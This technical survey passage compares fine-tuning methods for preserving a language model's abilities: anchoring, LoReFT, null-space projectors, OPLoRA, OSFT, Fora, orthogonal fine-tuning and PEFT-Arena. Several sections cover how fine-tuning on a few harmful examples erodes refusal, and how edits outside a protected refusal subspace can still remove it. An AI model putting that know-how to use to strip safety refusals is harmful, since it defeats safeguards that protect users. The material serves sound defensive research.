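Halving the rank or lowering the learning rate made the controller worse on both tests. Changing the backbone less was therefore not enough, although the run with the low learning rate may have been undertrained. Weight decay, which pulls the adapter towards zero, improved the LIBERO-PRO score by about one point, compared with seven for the anchor. Dalal and colleagues tried only one strength of weight decay, so the fairest comparison is probably with MAPS, an existing method designed to preserve the backbone. The anchor beat MAPS by 3.2 points on one test and 1.0 on the other.

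Full preservation can substantially reduce performance. The frozen backbone kept its representations intact but did worst on both tests. It also lost between 4.5 and 10.2 points on four standard sets of tasks with no perturbations, which didn't require generalising to anything unfamiliar.

Anchoring had a smaller drawback, which is that the backbone held less information about the familiar task, though that information transferred better to other tasks. Dalal and colleagues found this by training linear classifiers to read the robot's direction of motion from the backbone's last layer. On the kind of task used to fit them, the classifiers were right 86.0% of the time after standard training and 70.7% after anchored training. On a different set of tasks, they were right 21.4% of the time after standard training and 28.5% after anchored training.

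Dalal and colleagues recovered that loss by adding a second objective, which trains the backbone to name each movement's direction in words. With both objectives, the classifiers reached 94.4% and 30.3%, and success rates rose to 71.9% on LIBERO-PRO and 90.3% on LIBERO-Plus. Each training step took 28% longer than in standard training. The backbone still kept only about 65% of its original accuracy on questions about images, although its text representations had a CKA of 0.91 with the original ones. Standard training left a CKA of 0.34 in the last layer.

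### Freezing the weights and editing the activations

*Representation fine-tuning* reverses the arrangement. It leaves every weight as it was and inserts small trained functions that edit activations while the model runs. Removing the edits restores the original model exactly. The main version in *ReFT* (2024), called LoReFT, replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are r perpendicular unit vectors, where r is much smaller than the number of entries in h. Training learns R, W and b. The product Rh gives the current coordinates of h along the rows of R, and Wh + b gives the new ones. The formula replaces the old coordinates with the new ones, using Rᵀ to turn the change back into a full-length vector.

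If h = (2, 1) and R has the single row (0.6, 0.8), then Rh = 2. If Wh + b = 3, LoReFT adds (0.6, 0.8) to h, giving h′ = (2.6, 1.8). The coordinate along R is now 3, and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is the same as before. In general, LoReFT can't change any part of the activation that is perpendicular to the rows of R at the layer and token it edits.

With 4,096 dimensions and r = 8, the guarantee covers 4,088 dimensions, nearly the whole space. But R is learned to suit the task, so the eight directions that change may include ones that somebody wanted to protect. The edit can also change any activation in later layers, because those layers take the edited activation as input.

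Editing a small share of a model's activations can be enough to learn a task. With LLaMA-7B, LoReFT trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's total, against 0.826% for LoRA. It averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tests, compared with 74.7% for LoRA. LoRA did better on four arithmetic tests, averaging 46.9% to LoReFT's 42.6%, and on GSM8K it scored 37.5% to LoReFT's 26.0%. LoReFT edits activations only at a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and *ReFT* suggests that the edits' influence fades over the long written solutions that arithmetic requires.

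Freezing the weights doesn't by itself preserve behaviour. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with representation fine-tuning. Both runs quickly made the model comply with more harmful requests. Asif and Amiri also estimated a *refusal subspace*, a small set of directions that mediate refusal in the original model. In both runs, the activations for harmful requests came to have a smaller component in that subspace.

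### Keeping the edits out of a refusal subspace

The remedy is to choose a protected subspace first and restrict the edits to the remaining directions. Asif and Amiri add the penalty ‖P(h′ − h)‖² to the task loss, where P projects onto the refusal subspace, and they average it over the edited tokens and sum it over the edited layers. Unlike LDIFS, this penalty does not penalize movement in other directions. The constraint is soft, so the edits can still move activations within the refusal subspace if that lowers the task loss enough.

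Safety-Aware Gated Editing (SAGE), described in *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* (2026), confines its edits to directions perpendicular to the refusal subspace. It first estimates that subspace, then learns edits for the new task while the model's weights stay frozen. Some edits add a learned vector to an activation, and others multiply its entries by learned factors. A *gate* is a learned number that scales an edit, and a gate of zero switches the edit off. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same two kinds of edit to a model's attention heads. It gives each kind its own gate, so training can use one without the other, and pushes gates to exactly zero wherever an edit is unnecessary.

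Projection is the simplest way to impose such a constraint. Suppose the refusal direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (2, 1), and a multiplicative edit would raise the first entry by half. The proposed change is (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along u. Subtracting that component leaves (0.64, −0.48), so the edited activation is (2.64, 0.52), and its dot product with u is still 2. However, the projected edit is only 0.8 times as long as the proposed one. If the task requires moving activations along u itself, projection removes the edit entirely.

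SAGE's tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and small amounts of training data from two question-answering benchmarks, ARC and BoolQ. On three collections of harmful requests, attacks succeeded less often against SAGE than against standard parameter-efficient fine-tuning or activation editing without the constraint. The comparison with unconstrained editing is more informative because it isolates the effect of protecting the subspace. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* describes accuracy on the new tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, as "competitive", which could still mean some loss on both. ARC and BoolQ require only short answers, so they don't test the long written solutions on which LoReFT fell behind LoRA.

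An edit perpendicular to the refusal subspace can still remove refusal. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes refusal and the second encodes whether the request is harmful. For a harmful request the activation is (0, 1), and the next layer adds the second coordinate to the first, giving (1, 1). An edit that changes (0, 1) to (0, 0) is perpendicular to the refusal direction, but the next layer then outputs (0, 0), so the refusal never appears. Asif and Amiri cite evidence from real models that perpendicular directions can still affect each other when someone intervenes on them.

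## How can an update be kept out of chosen directions?

SAGE projects its edits to activations, and the same operation works on weight updates. Projected updates can leave a layer's outputs on chosen inputs exactly unchanged, however long training continues.

### Deriving the projector

Let the columns of X be the activations that a layer receives when the original model uses the ability we want to protect, with one column for each token of the calibration inputs. The original layer outputs WX and the fine-tuned layer outputs (W + ΔW)X. These are equal exactly when

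ΔWX = 0

Each entry of ΔWX is the dot product of a row of ΔW with a column of X. For ΔWX to be zero, every row of ΔW must therefore be perpendicular to every protected activation. A nonzero update can meet this condition only if the protected activations do not span the whole input space.

X can have millions of columns, so it is easier to look for the unused directions in the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ, whose size depends only on the number of entries in an activation. For any direction v,

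vᵀCv = ‖Xᵀv‖²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products of v with each protected activation. It is zero exactly when v is perpendicular to all of them, so C and X have the same unused directions. The eigenvectors of C are mutually perpendicular directions that C only rescales, and each one's eigenvalue equals this sum for that direction.

In real models, few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so one has to choose a threshold. A common choice is to protect the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, taking just enough of them to account for 99% of the sum of all eigenvalues. If these eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix Q, the projector P = I − QQᵀ removes the component of a vector that lies in the protected subspace, and training uses ΔWP in place of ΔW. The protection is approximate because up to 1% of the activations' total squared length remains after projection, and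 the update can still act on it.

Suppose the only protected direction is q = (0.6, 0.8). Then I − qqᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying this matrix by q gives (0.384 − 0.384, −0.288 + 0.288) = (0, 0), so no projected update can change the output for q. As in the SAGE example, the projection maps the task input (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which removes the 36% of its squared length that lay along q.

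Projection slows learning by changing the gradient step on an input k from −ηgkᵀ to −ηg(Pk)ᵀ. The effect on the output for k is then proportional to k·Pk, which is 0.64 here instead of 1. A larger update can make up the difference, but it may affect other inputs. To raise one output by 1 for the input (1, 0), an unprojected update can use the row (1, 0), which has no effect on the input (0, 1). A projected update has to use (1, −0.75), so protecting q lowers the output for the unprotected input (0, 1) by 0.75.

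Protecting more directions leaves less room to learn. If the protected directions q₁, …, qₖ are perpendicular unit vectors, removing them from a task input x of length one leaves 1 − (q₁·x)² − … − (qₖ·x)² of its squared length. Each new direction can reduce that share but never increase it. If x lies in the protected subspace, the layer can't learn a new response to it.

### Reading and writing

Multiplying ΔW on the right by a projector P controls which input directions the update responds to, and multiplying on the left controls which output directions it changes. A rank-1 update ΔW = baᵀ changes the output for h by b(a·h), so it responds only to the component of h along a and changes the output only along b. The right projector replaces a with Pa, and the left projector replaces b with Pb.

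Left and right projectors give different guarantees. Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), whose largest singular value has input and output directions that are both (1, 0). A left projector that protects the output direction forces the first row of the update ΔW to be zero. The first output coordinate then stays the same for every input, but the second row of ΔW can still be (1, 0), which changes the output for (1, 0) from (3, 0) to (3, 1). A right projector that protects the input direction keeps the output for (1, 0) at (3, 0), but the update can still change the first output coordinate for other inputs. Using both projectors leaves only one of ΔW's four entries free, the bottom-right one.

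### From image classifiers to language models

In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) used the right projector to train image classifiers on a sequence of tasks. After each task, they ran a sample of its images through the network and used an SVD to find the leading directions of each layer's activations. They stored those directions and removed the gradient's components along them during all later tasks. On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, the final network averaged 72.5% accuracy with no measurable forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, reached 68.8%, and training on all the tasks at once reached 79.6%.

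However, the memory can fill up. After training on five unrelated image datasets, the stored directions ruled out 78% of the gradient space. Once they rule out all of it, the network can't learn anything new.

Adam-NSCL, another method from 2021, computes its projector from the covariance matrix. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) writes the projector as UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the matrix's eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. This equals I − QQᵀ when Q contains all the other eigenvectors. *LibContinual* (2025) notes that both methods limit how well a network can learn new tasks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) adds that such projection struggles or breaks down when the tasks' inputs overlap substantially. It also prevents improvement on old tasks, since ΔWX = 0 rules out helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

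In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) measured how much room was left in Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The inputs to its attention layers have 2,048 dimensions. At a 99% threshold, an average of 702 of these dimensions were free across six layers, with 1,378 free in the first layer and 393 in layer 30.

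Their adapter has the form ΔW = BCNᵀ, where the columns of N are the free directions. Training changes B and C but not N, so every update satisfies the constraint. They fine-tuned the model separately on eight commonsense tasks and one task on using software tools. With ordinary LoRA, average accuracy on the original mathematics benchmark fell from 63.8% to 13.9%. With the new adapter it was 63.2%, and average accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same as with LoRA (84.6% against 84.7%).

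LoRA probably did some of its damage to the model's habit of writing out solutions rather than to its knowledge. One LoRA model scored zero on GSM8K but still scored 42% on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, down from 66%. The comparable model with the new adapter scored 84.3% on GSM8K, against 84.2% before fine-tuning, even though the calibration inputs came from a different set of problems. Sixty-four calibration examples were enough for stable retention. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 80% changed retention little, but retention dropped sharply at 75%.

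Building the projector into the update is safer than projecting the gradient, because optimisers can undo the projection. Adam, which is often used to train language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, this turns the projected gradient (0.64, −0.48) into roughly (1, −1), whose dot product with q is −0.2 instead of zero. Saha and colleagues avoided this by using plain gradient descent.

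### Protecting the largest directions of the weights

An alternative is to take the protected directions from the weights themselves, which requires no calibration inputs. Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, compute the SVD of each original matrix W, select its k strongest singular pieces and project the adapter on both sides:

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

The columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the output and input directions of those k pieces. The right projector maps each protected input direction vᵢ to zero, so (W + ΔW)vᵢ = Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. Similarly, the left projector ensures that (W + ΔW)ᵀuᵢ = Wᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ. Each protected piece therefore keeps its input direction, output direction and strength. It may no longer be among the k strongest, though, because the formula doesn't limit how strong the other pieces become.

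Xiong and Xie tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B with k = 128. After training on 100,000 mathematics examples, it scored 49.4% on GSM8K, against 44.9% for LoRA. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions outside the training data, it scored 67.3% against 62.2%. On two other tests outside the training data, it led by less than one point. After commonsense training, it led LoRA by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on three tests of other abilities, and with k = 16 all three scores were identical to LoRA's. The comparison includes only fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how much each method made the model forget. On the commonsense data, training took 19% longer than with LoRA.

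*Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2026) develops orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT) for sequences of tasks. OSFT applies the idea to full fine-tuning by freezing the strongest singular pieces of each matrix and training the rest. The frozen share is 0.1 + 0.7I, where I is the cosine between a layer's inputs and outputs, divided by the average cosine over all layers. OSFT therefore freezes 80% of the pieces in a layer with an average cosine, and more in layers that change their inputs less.

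The paper's formula for the projected gradient protects less than its description as "strictly orthogonal" suggests. For a gradient G, the formula is G − UUᵀGVVᵀ, where U and V hold the protected output and input directions. This removes only the part of the update that maps protected inputs to protected outputs. In the two-by-two example, it holds one entry fixed and leaves three free, so the output for (1, 0) can still change. The implementation is stricter because it trains the input and output directions of the weaker pieces and uses projected gradients to keep them perpendicular to the frozen ones, which has the same effect as projecting on both sides. But Nayak and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the directions may stay only approximately perpendicular.

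Experiments with OSFT show that both the projection and the size of the frozen share affect performance. On five text-classification tasks with LLaMA-2 7B, OSFT averaged 79.6%. Without the projection, the average fell to 31.2%. Halving the two settings that determine the frozen share lowered the average from 79.6% to 51.5%, and raising them to 0.7 and 1.0 lowered it to 48.0%.

On TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, OSFT reached an average accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning. Very little of this gain came from reduced forgetting, since accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 7.1 points with OSFT and 8.3 without it. Most of the gain was already there when the model first learned each task. The model kept its general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy rising from 46.6% to 47.7%, but its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 26.1% to 7.7%.

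Nayak and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to training data without worked reasoning. The freezing schedule may also have contributed. Besides the formula above, they used a schedule that freezes (i − 1)/n of the pieces for task i of n, so training on the first task is unconstrained. Over eight tasks, this leaves an average of 56% of the pieces trainable, the same figure they report for TRACE.

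OSFT also assumes that the activations of earlier tasks lie mostly along the strongest input directions of the weights. If they don't, training the weaker pieces will disturb those tasks. Nayak and colleagues checked this assumption on one matrix in another model, Granite 8B, using data from a task it had already learned. The activations had average sizes of 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8 along the three strongest directions, which supports the assumption for that matrix.

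### Fora: one projector from the weights and one from the activations

Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, take the output directions from the weights and the input directions from the activations:

ΔW = P_U M P_Q + U₂D_δV₂ᵀ

In the first term, M is a full trainable matrix. P_U = I − U₁U₁ᵀ stops it from writing to the 100 strongest output directions of the original weights. P_Q = I − QQᵀ stops it from reading the 16 leading directions of the activations on 500 to 1,000 unlabeled calibration inputs. The second term is a narrow *spectral channel*. U₂ and V₂ contain the weights' remaining singular directions, and D_δ is a diagonal matrix of trainable numbers. This term can strengthen or weaken existing pairings of input and output directions, but it can't create new pairings.

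Zhou and Xie prove three propositions about this update:

1. U₁ᵀP_U M P_Q = 0, so the first term never writes to the protected output directions.
2. P_U M P_Q x = 0 for any input x in the span of Q, so the first term has no effect on protected inputs.
3. For those inputs, ΔWx = U₂D_δV₂ᵀx, so only the spectral channel can change the response.

In the example with W = (3, 0), (0, 1), if we protect the output direction (1, 0) and the input direction q = (0.6, 0.8), the first row of ΔW is zero and the second is c(0.8, −0.6) + (0, δ), where c comes from M. The layer's output for q changes from (1.8, 0.8) to (1.8, 0.8 + 0.8δ), whatever the value of c. Its output for the task input (1, 0) changes from (3, 0) to (3, 0.8c), so the layer can still learn.

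Fora therefore freezes its responses to protected inputs only if δ = 0. The formula limits how many numbers the channel has but not how large they can become, although Zhou and Xie describe the channel as bounded. When they trained the channel alone on a set of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.7%, not much better than the 20.4% after ordinary LoRA. In the main experiments, leaving out the channel did not affect retention and affected learning slightly at most.

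Those experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model. Zhou and Xie first used 5,000 examples to strengthen either its English–Chinese translation or its school mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a new task while trying to protect the first ability. In the COGS task, the model translates sentences into logical formulas. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the correct text, so lower is better. chrF scores a translation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference translation. LwF (*learning without forgetting*) penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the new task's inputs. Each cell gives the result for the new task, then the result for the protected ability, both averaged over five runs.

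| Method | COGS accuracy / translation perplexity | GSM8K accuracy / translation perplexity | Translation chrF / GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – / 4.35 | – / 4.35 | – / 49.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.0% / 4.74 | 46.1% / 4.40 | 0.396 / 47.4% |
| EWC | 98.8% / 4.77 | 46.6% / 4.40 | 0.395 / 47.3% |
| L2SP | 98.5% / 4.75 | 46.7% / 4.40 | 0.394 / 47.1% |
| LwF | 92.1% / 4.39 | 46.1% / 4.34 | 0.395 / 48.3% |
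| Fora | 98.7% / 4.39 | 46.9% / 4.35 | 0.390 / 48.8% |

EWC and L2SP, the two penalties on weight changes, gave essentially no protection. LwF protected translation as well as Fora did, but it lowered the COGS score by almost seven points. In the second setting, there was little damage to prevent, since full fine-tuning raised perplexity by only 0.05. In the third, Fora reduced the drop in GSM8K score from 2.3 points to 0.9, but its translations were slightly worse. The differences are small, but in all three settings Fora retained the protected ability better than full fine-tuning in each of the five runs.

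Protecting sixteen directions per layer was enough for these results, and in the third setting any number from 4 to 64 gave GSM8K accuracies between 48.6% and 49.0%. The source of the directions mattered more than their number, because the benefit disappeared when Zhou and Xie protected the weights' strongest input directions instead. With a low-rank M, Fora scored 94.5% on COGS with a translation perplexity of 4.38, while LoRA scored 95.4% with a perplexity of 4.54. All this evidence comes from one small model, and the protected abilities were ones it had just been trained on.

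### Where the guarantee stops

The condition ΔWX = 0 applies to a single matrix and the activations it received in the original model. With a threshold, each layer's output still changes slightly, so the inputs to later layers can drift into directions that their projectors don't cover.

Even within one layer, the guarantee covers only inputs in the span of the calibration inputs, or only those in the span of Q if a threshold is used. Fang and colleagues' GSM8K result shows that calibrating on one set of problems can protect performance on another, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

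Like an anchor on whole activations, a threshold on squared length favours strong features. In the earlier example of two features with strengths 10 and 0.3, the weaker one contributes 0.09% of the total squared length, so a 99% threshold leaves it unprotected. The projector that Peng and colleagues use to preserve refusals could therefore miss a weak feature that refusals depend on.

The condition ΔWX = 0 can also be too strict, because it forbids changes to a layer's output that would do no harm later in the network. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a condition based on *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss on protected examples rises as the weights move. The paper proves that, for a single layer and under a standard approximation, every update with ΔWX = 0 lies in a direction of zero curvature. The reverse isn't true, so the curvature condition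 can allow many more updates. For each pair of an input and an output direction, the method multiplies how strongly the protected inputs use the input direction by how sensitive the loss is to the output direction, and blocks the pair only if the product is large. An update can therefore act on an input direction that the protected inputs use, as long as it changes the output only in directions that have little effect on the loss.

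Ikram and colleagues tested this by teaching LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 facts. With their method, the model answered 80.5% of the edited questions acceptably and scored 76.0% on GSM8K, up from 73.5% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind scored 46.8% on the edited questions and 50.0% on GSM8K. Adam-NSCL, which uses the activation condition, did worse on both, scoring 16.6% and 39.5%. By contrast, Fang and colleagues had found that Adam-NSCL kept mathematics accuracy at 63.3% while learning the new tasks almost as well as LoRA. The experiments differ in model, task and training settings, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

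## What does orthogonal fine-tuning preserve?

The name "orthogonal" covers two kinds of method. The projectors described above, including those in OPLoRA and OSFT, keep an update orthogonal, or perpendicular, to a protected subspace. *Orthogonal fine-tuning* (OFT) instead multiplies a layer's weights by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. OFT has no protected set of inputs, but it preserves how a layer's neurons are arranged relative to one another. It is unclear how much of a model's ability depends on that arrangement.

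### Rotating every neuron together

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, developed the method for models that generate images from text. They wanted to teach such a model to draw a particular subject or follow an outline without spoiling its other images. They write a layer's neurons as the columns of W, so the output for an input x is Wᵀx, and they train a matrix R:

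W = RW₀, where RᵀR = I

Orthogonal fine-tuning changes each neuron w to Rw, where R is an orthogonal matrix. Because RᵀR = I, the dot product of two rotated neurons, wᵢᵀRᵀRwⱼ, still equals wᵢ·wⱼ. Every neuron therefore keeps its length and every pair keeps its angle, however long training continues.

OFT also preserves the singular values of W₀. If W₀ = UΣVᵀ, then RW₀ = (RU)ΣVᵀ, and the columns of RU are still perpendicular unit vectors. Because the output is Wᵀx, the columns of U are the layer's input directions and the columns of V are its output directions. OFT therefore changes the input directions but not the output directions or their singular values.

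Qiu and colleagues motivate the method with a quantity called *hyperspherical energy*, which measures how closely a layer's neurons crowd together:

HE(W) = Σ ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖⁻¹, summed over all i ≠ j

where ŵᵢ is neuron i scaled to length one. The sum counts each pair twice, so two perpendicular neurons have an energy of 1.41, and two neurons at 60° have an energy of 2. They hypothesise that a good fine-tuned model should have nearly the same energy as the original. OFT guarantees this, but it also guarantees much more. The energy is a single number that ignores the neurons' lengths and that many sets of angles can share, whereas OFT fixes each length and each angle separately.

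Training has to keep R orthogonal at every step. The *Cayley parameterisation* does this by training a different matrix, Q, whose entries satisfy Q = −Qᵀ, and computing

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

Any such Q gives an orthogonal R, and Q = 0 gives R = I, so training starts from the original model. In two dimensions, Q has one free number, t. When t = 0.5, R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation of 53°. The formula can produce rotations but not reflections, and Qiu and colleagues found that this restriction made no difference in practice.

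For a layer with 4,096 inputs, a full rotation R has about 8.4 million free parameters, which is too many for large models. Qiu and colleagues therefore build R from small square blocks along the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. With blocks of size 32, R has 63,488 free parameters, close to the 65,536 that a rank-8 LoRA trains on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. However, each input entry can then mix only with the 31 others in its block.

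### The layer reads a rotated input

Rewriting the output shows what OFT leaves open:

(RW₀)ᵀx = W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx)

The fine-tuned layer behaves the same as the original layer with a rotated input. For example, if its two neurons are (3, 0) and (0, 1) and R is the 53° rotation above, they become (1.8, 2.4) and (−0.8, 0.6), which still have lengths 3 and 1 and are still perpendicular. But the output for the input (1, 0) changes from (3, 0) to (1.8, −0.8). If that input direction encodes a feature such as "this request is harmful", the neuron that detected it now responds 40% less, and the other neuron, which did not respond to it before, now does.

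The geometry of the activations can change too. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) used to give perpendicular outputs, (3, 0) and (0, 1). They now give (1.8, −0.8) and (2.4, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.79. The rotation in the earlier example preserved all dot products between outputs only because the original matrix was the identity, which scales every direction equally. When a layer amplifies some directions more than others, rotating its neurons can mix features that it used to keep separate.

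Qiu and colleagues' experiments are suggestive at best as support for preserving the angles between neurons. In one, they trained a network to compress and rebuild photographs of flowers, then replaced each neuron's dot product with the cosine of the angle between the neuron and its input. The network still rebuilt the images almost perfectly, but this experiment tested the angle between a neuron and its input, which OFT changes, and not the angles between neurons that OFT preserves. In another, they removed the orthogonality constraint from R, and the model no longer produced any realistic images. The constraint clearly stabilised training in that setting. But an unconstrained R can also stretch activations by any amount, so the failure doesn't show that the angles themselves store the model's knowledge.

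OFT also doesn't limit how far R can rotate the neurons, so rotations of 1° and 90° both satisfy the same guarantee. Qiu and colleagues propose a variant, constrained OFT, that keeps the fine-tuned neurons within a fixed distance of the original ones.

### PSOFT: rotating only the strongest directions

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*, replace the blocks with a rotation of the layer's strongest singular directions. Their method, PSOFT, splits W₀ into its r strongest singular pieces and a remainder, and inserts a small r-by-r rotation into the first part:

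W = UᵣRΣᵣVᵣᵀ + W_res

PSOFT trains only R, which rotates the input's r coordinates along the layer's leading input directions among themselves. The layer then processes them as before. Unlike OFT, PSOFT therefore guarantees that the output stays exactly the same for any input with no component along those r directions. OPLoRA makes the opposite choice, protecting the strongest pieces and training the rest.

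R has to go in the right place. Wu and colleagues write the strong part as a product AB, put R between the two factors, and show that the neurons keep their angles and lengths when

RᵀAᵀAR = AᵀA

The formula above uses A = Uᵣ, so AᵀA = I and every orthogonal R qualifies. Another common split of the matrix gives each factor the square root of the strengths. In the two-neuron example, the same 53° rotation would then change the neurons' lengths from 3 and 1 to 2.27 and 1.51, and the angle between them from 90° to 119°. The choice of split also affected accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A small language model scored 85.9% with the first split and 71.1% with the second.

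Wu and colleagues relax the constraint because a strict rotation may not adapt the model enough. They add a vector of trainable scaling factors on each side of R, initialized to one. The neurons' angles and lengths can then change during training, but the guarantee for inputs outside the r directions still holds. On GSM8K, with LLaMA-3.2-3B and roughly equal numbers of trained parameters, PSOFT scored 63.1% with the scaling factors and 62.8% without them. Block-diagonal OFT scored 61.0% and LoRA 60.8%. PSOFT used 36 GB of memory and LoRA used 32 GB, while three other variants of OFT exceeded the 80 GB available.

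Even the strict version is only approximately orthogonal in practice. To save time, PSOFT and the current version of OFT approximate the inverse in the Cayley formula with the first few terms of a series. In the 53° example, using as many terms as Wu and colleagues do makes every neuron 1.6% too long, and the error grows quickly with the angle. A more serious problem is that Wu and colleagues' main comparisons cover accuracy on the new tasks, memory and speed, but not retention, so they don't show that preserving this geometry preserves any of the model's abilities.

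### PEFT-Arena: retention at equal parameter budgets

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured both how well models learned a new skill and how much general ability they kept. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 50,000 worked mathematics solutions, and separately on 23,000 medical examples. The mathematics score is the average on three sets of competition-style problems, and the general ability score is the average on tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. The table shows how these scores changed from the original model after training on mathematics, in percentage points. KeepLoRA is orthogonal in the other sense, because it keeps LoRA's updates away from the leading singular subspace.

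| Method | Trained parameters (Qwen) | Qwen, mathematics / general | Llama, mathematics / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.61 billion | +15.33 / −12.74 | +6.27 / −13.20 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 17.6 million | +11.63 / −2.60 | +2.97 / −12.30 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +7.17 / −7.75 | −3.56 / −16.46 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 million | +5.23 / −3.22 | −12.43 / −12.29 |
| OFT, block size 64 | 35.7 million | +10.93 / −11.00 | +1.67 / −13.28 |
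| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 million | +9.57 / −12.06 | −2.66 / −15.48 |
| OFT, block size 128 | 71.9 million | +12.47 / −9.99 | +4.60 / −16.76 |

On Qwen, orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) with block size 32 learned three quarters as much as full fine-tuning and lost a fifth as much general ability. It also beat LoRA on both measures at a similar budget. At twice the budget, OFT lost 11.00 points and LoRA lost 12.06, so most of OFT's advantage in retention was gone. On Llama, OFT did better than LoRA but not clearly better than full fine-tuning, because it lost 0.9 points less than full fine-tuning but learned less than half as much. When fine-tuned on medicine, the Llama model with block size 32 lost 12.53 points of general ability and got 1.94 points worse at medicine.

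All three OFT rows have the same mathematical guarantee. OFT preserves neuron angles and singular values equally well at block sizes 32 and 64, yet the loss on Qwen was four times as large at 64, so the guarantee alone can't explain the good result. Chance may explain part of it, because Huang and colleagues trained each model once, and the losses don't rise steadily with block size. They also used the same learning rate for every method except full fine-tuning, and that rate may suit some methods better than others. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the original OFT paper.

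Some of the measured forgetting is probably a change in how the models answer rather than a loss of knowledge. In additional tests, Llama scored 12.7% on WinoGrande after full fine-tuning on mathematics. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so a model that had only lost the relevant knowledge would score near 50% by guessing. This one must often have failed to give either answer in the expected form. Its MMLU score was 59.8%, not far below the 62.4% Llama scored after full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

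Huang and colleagues also compared activations on the general tests before and after fine-tuning. For a selected module, the average CKA between the two was 0.93 for OFT, 0.87 for full fine-tuning and 0.86 for LoRA. It was only 0.44 for PiSSA, a LoRA variant that trains the components with the largest singular values, and PiSSA also caused the most forgetting. Across 20 fine-tuned models and eight locations, the correlation between CKA and forgetting was −0.76. OFT preserved the geometry of activations fairly well in these runs, although its construction does not guarantee this.

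Multiplying Q by a number below one after training partly undoes the rotation but keeps R orthogonal, so the guarantee still holds. For the Qwen model with block size 32, shrinking Q to 63% of its trained size raised the mathematics score from 46.9% to 48.1% and general ability from 44.4% to 47.5%, slightly above the original model's 47.0%. The amount of rotation evidently mattered, and OFT doesn't limit it. The later layers had rotated much more than the early ones, and reducing every layer's rotation to match that of the least-rotated layer gave almost as good a result, with 47.8% in mathematics and 46.9% in general ability.

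Keeping the partly reversed weights a rotation of the original ones also seems to have mattered. With Q at 55% of its trained size, the model scored 45.8% on mathematics and 48.6% on general ability. Huang and colleagues compared this with a weighted average of 30% fine-tuned and 70% original weights, which generally isn't a rotation of the original and scored 43.9% on both. Scaling back the updates of LoRA and its relatives also recovered general ability with little loss of the new skill, so the benefit of partial reversal isn't limited to OFT.

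The training method mattered more than the choice of adapter. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. On Qwen, this raised the mathematics score by 12.27 points with full fine-tuning, 12.60 with OFT and 11.63 with LoRA. General ability also rose by 1 to 2 points in all three cases, so there was no forgetting for OFT to prevent. On Llama, OFT lost 2.98 points of general ability, while the other two methods each lost less than one. Huang and colleagues found that OFT rotated the singular vectors almost uniformly under reinforcement learning, but that the rotation spiked sharply in particular layers and components under supervised training.

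### RPSFT: penalising change in the leading block

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that rotating the leading singular directions causes forgetting. Its method, RPSFT, trains all the weights and adds a soft penalty for each matrix:

λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

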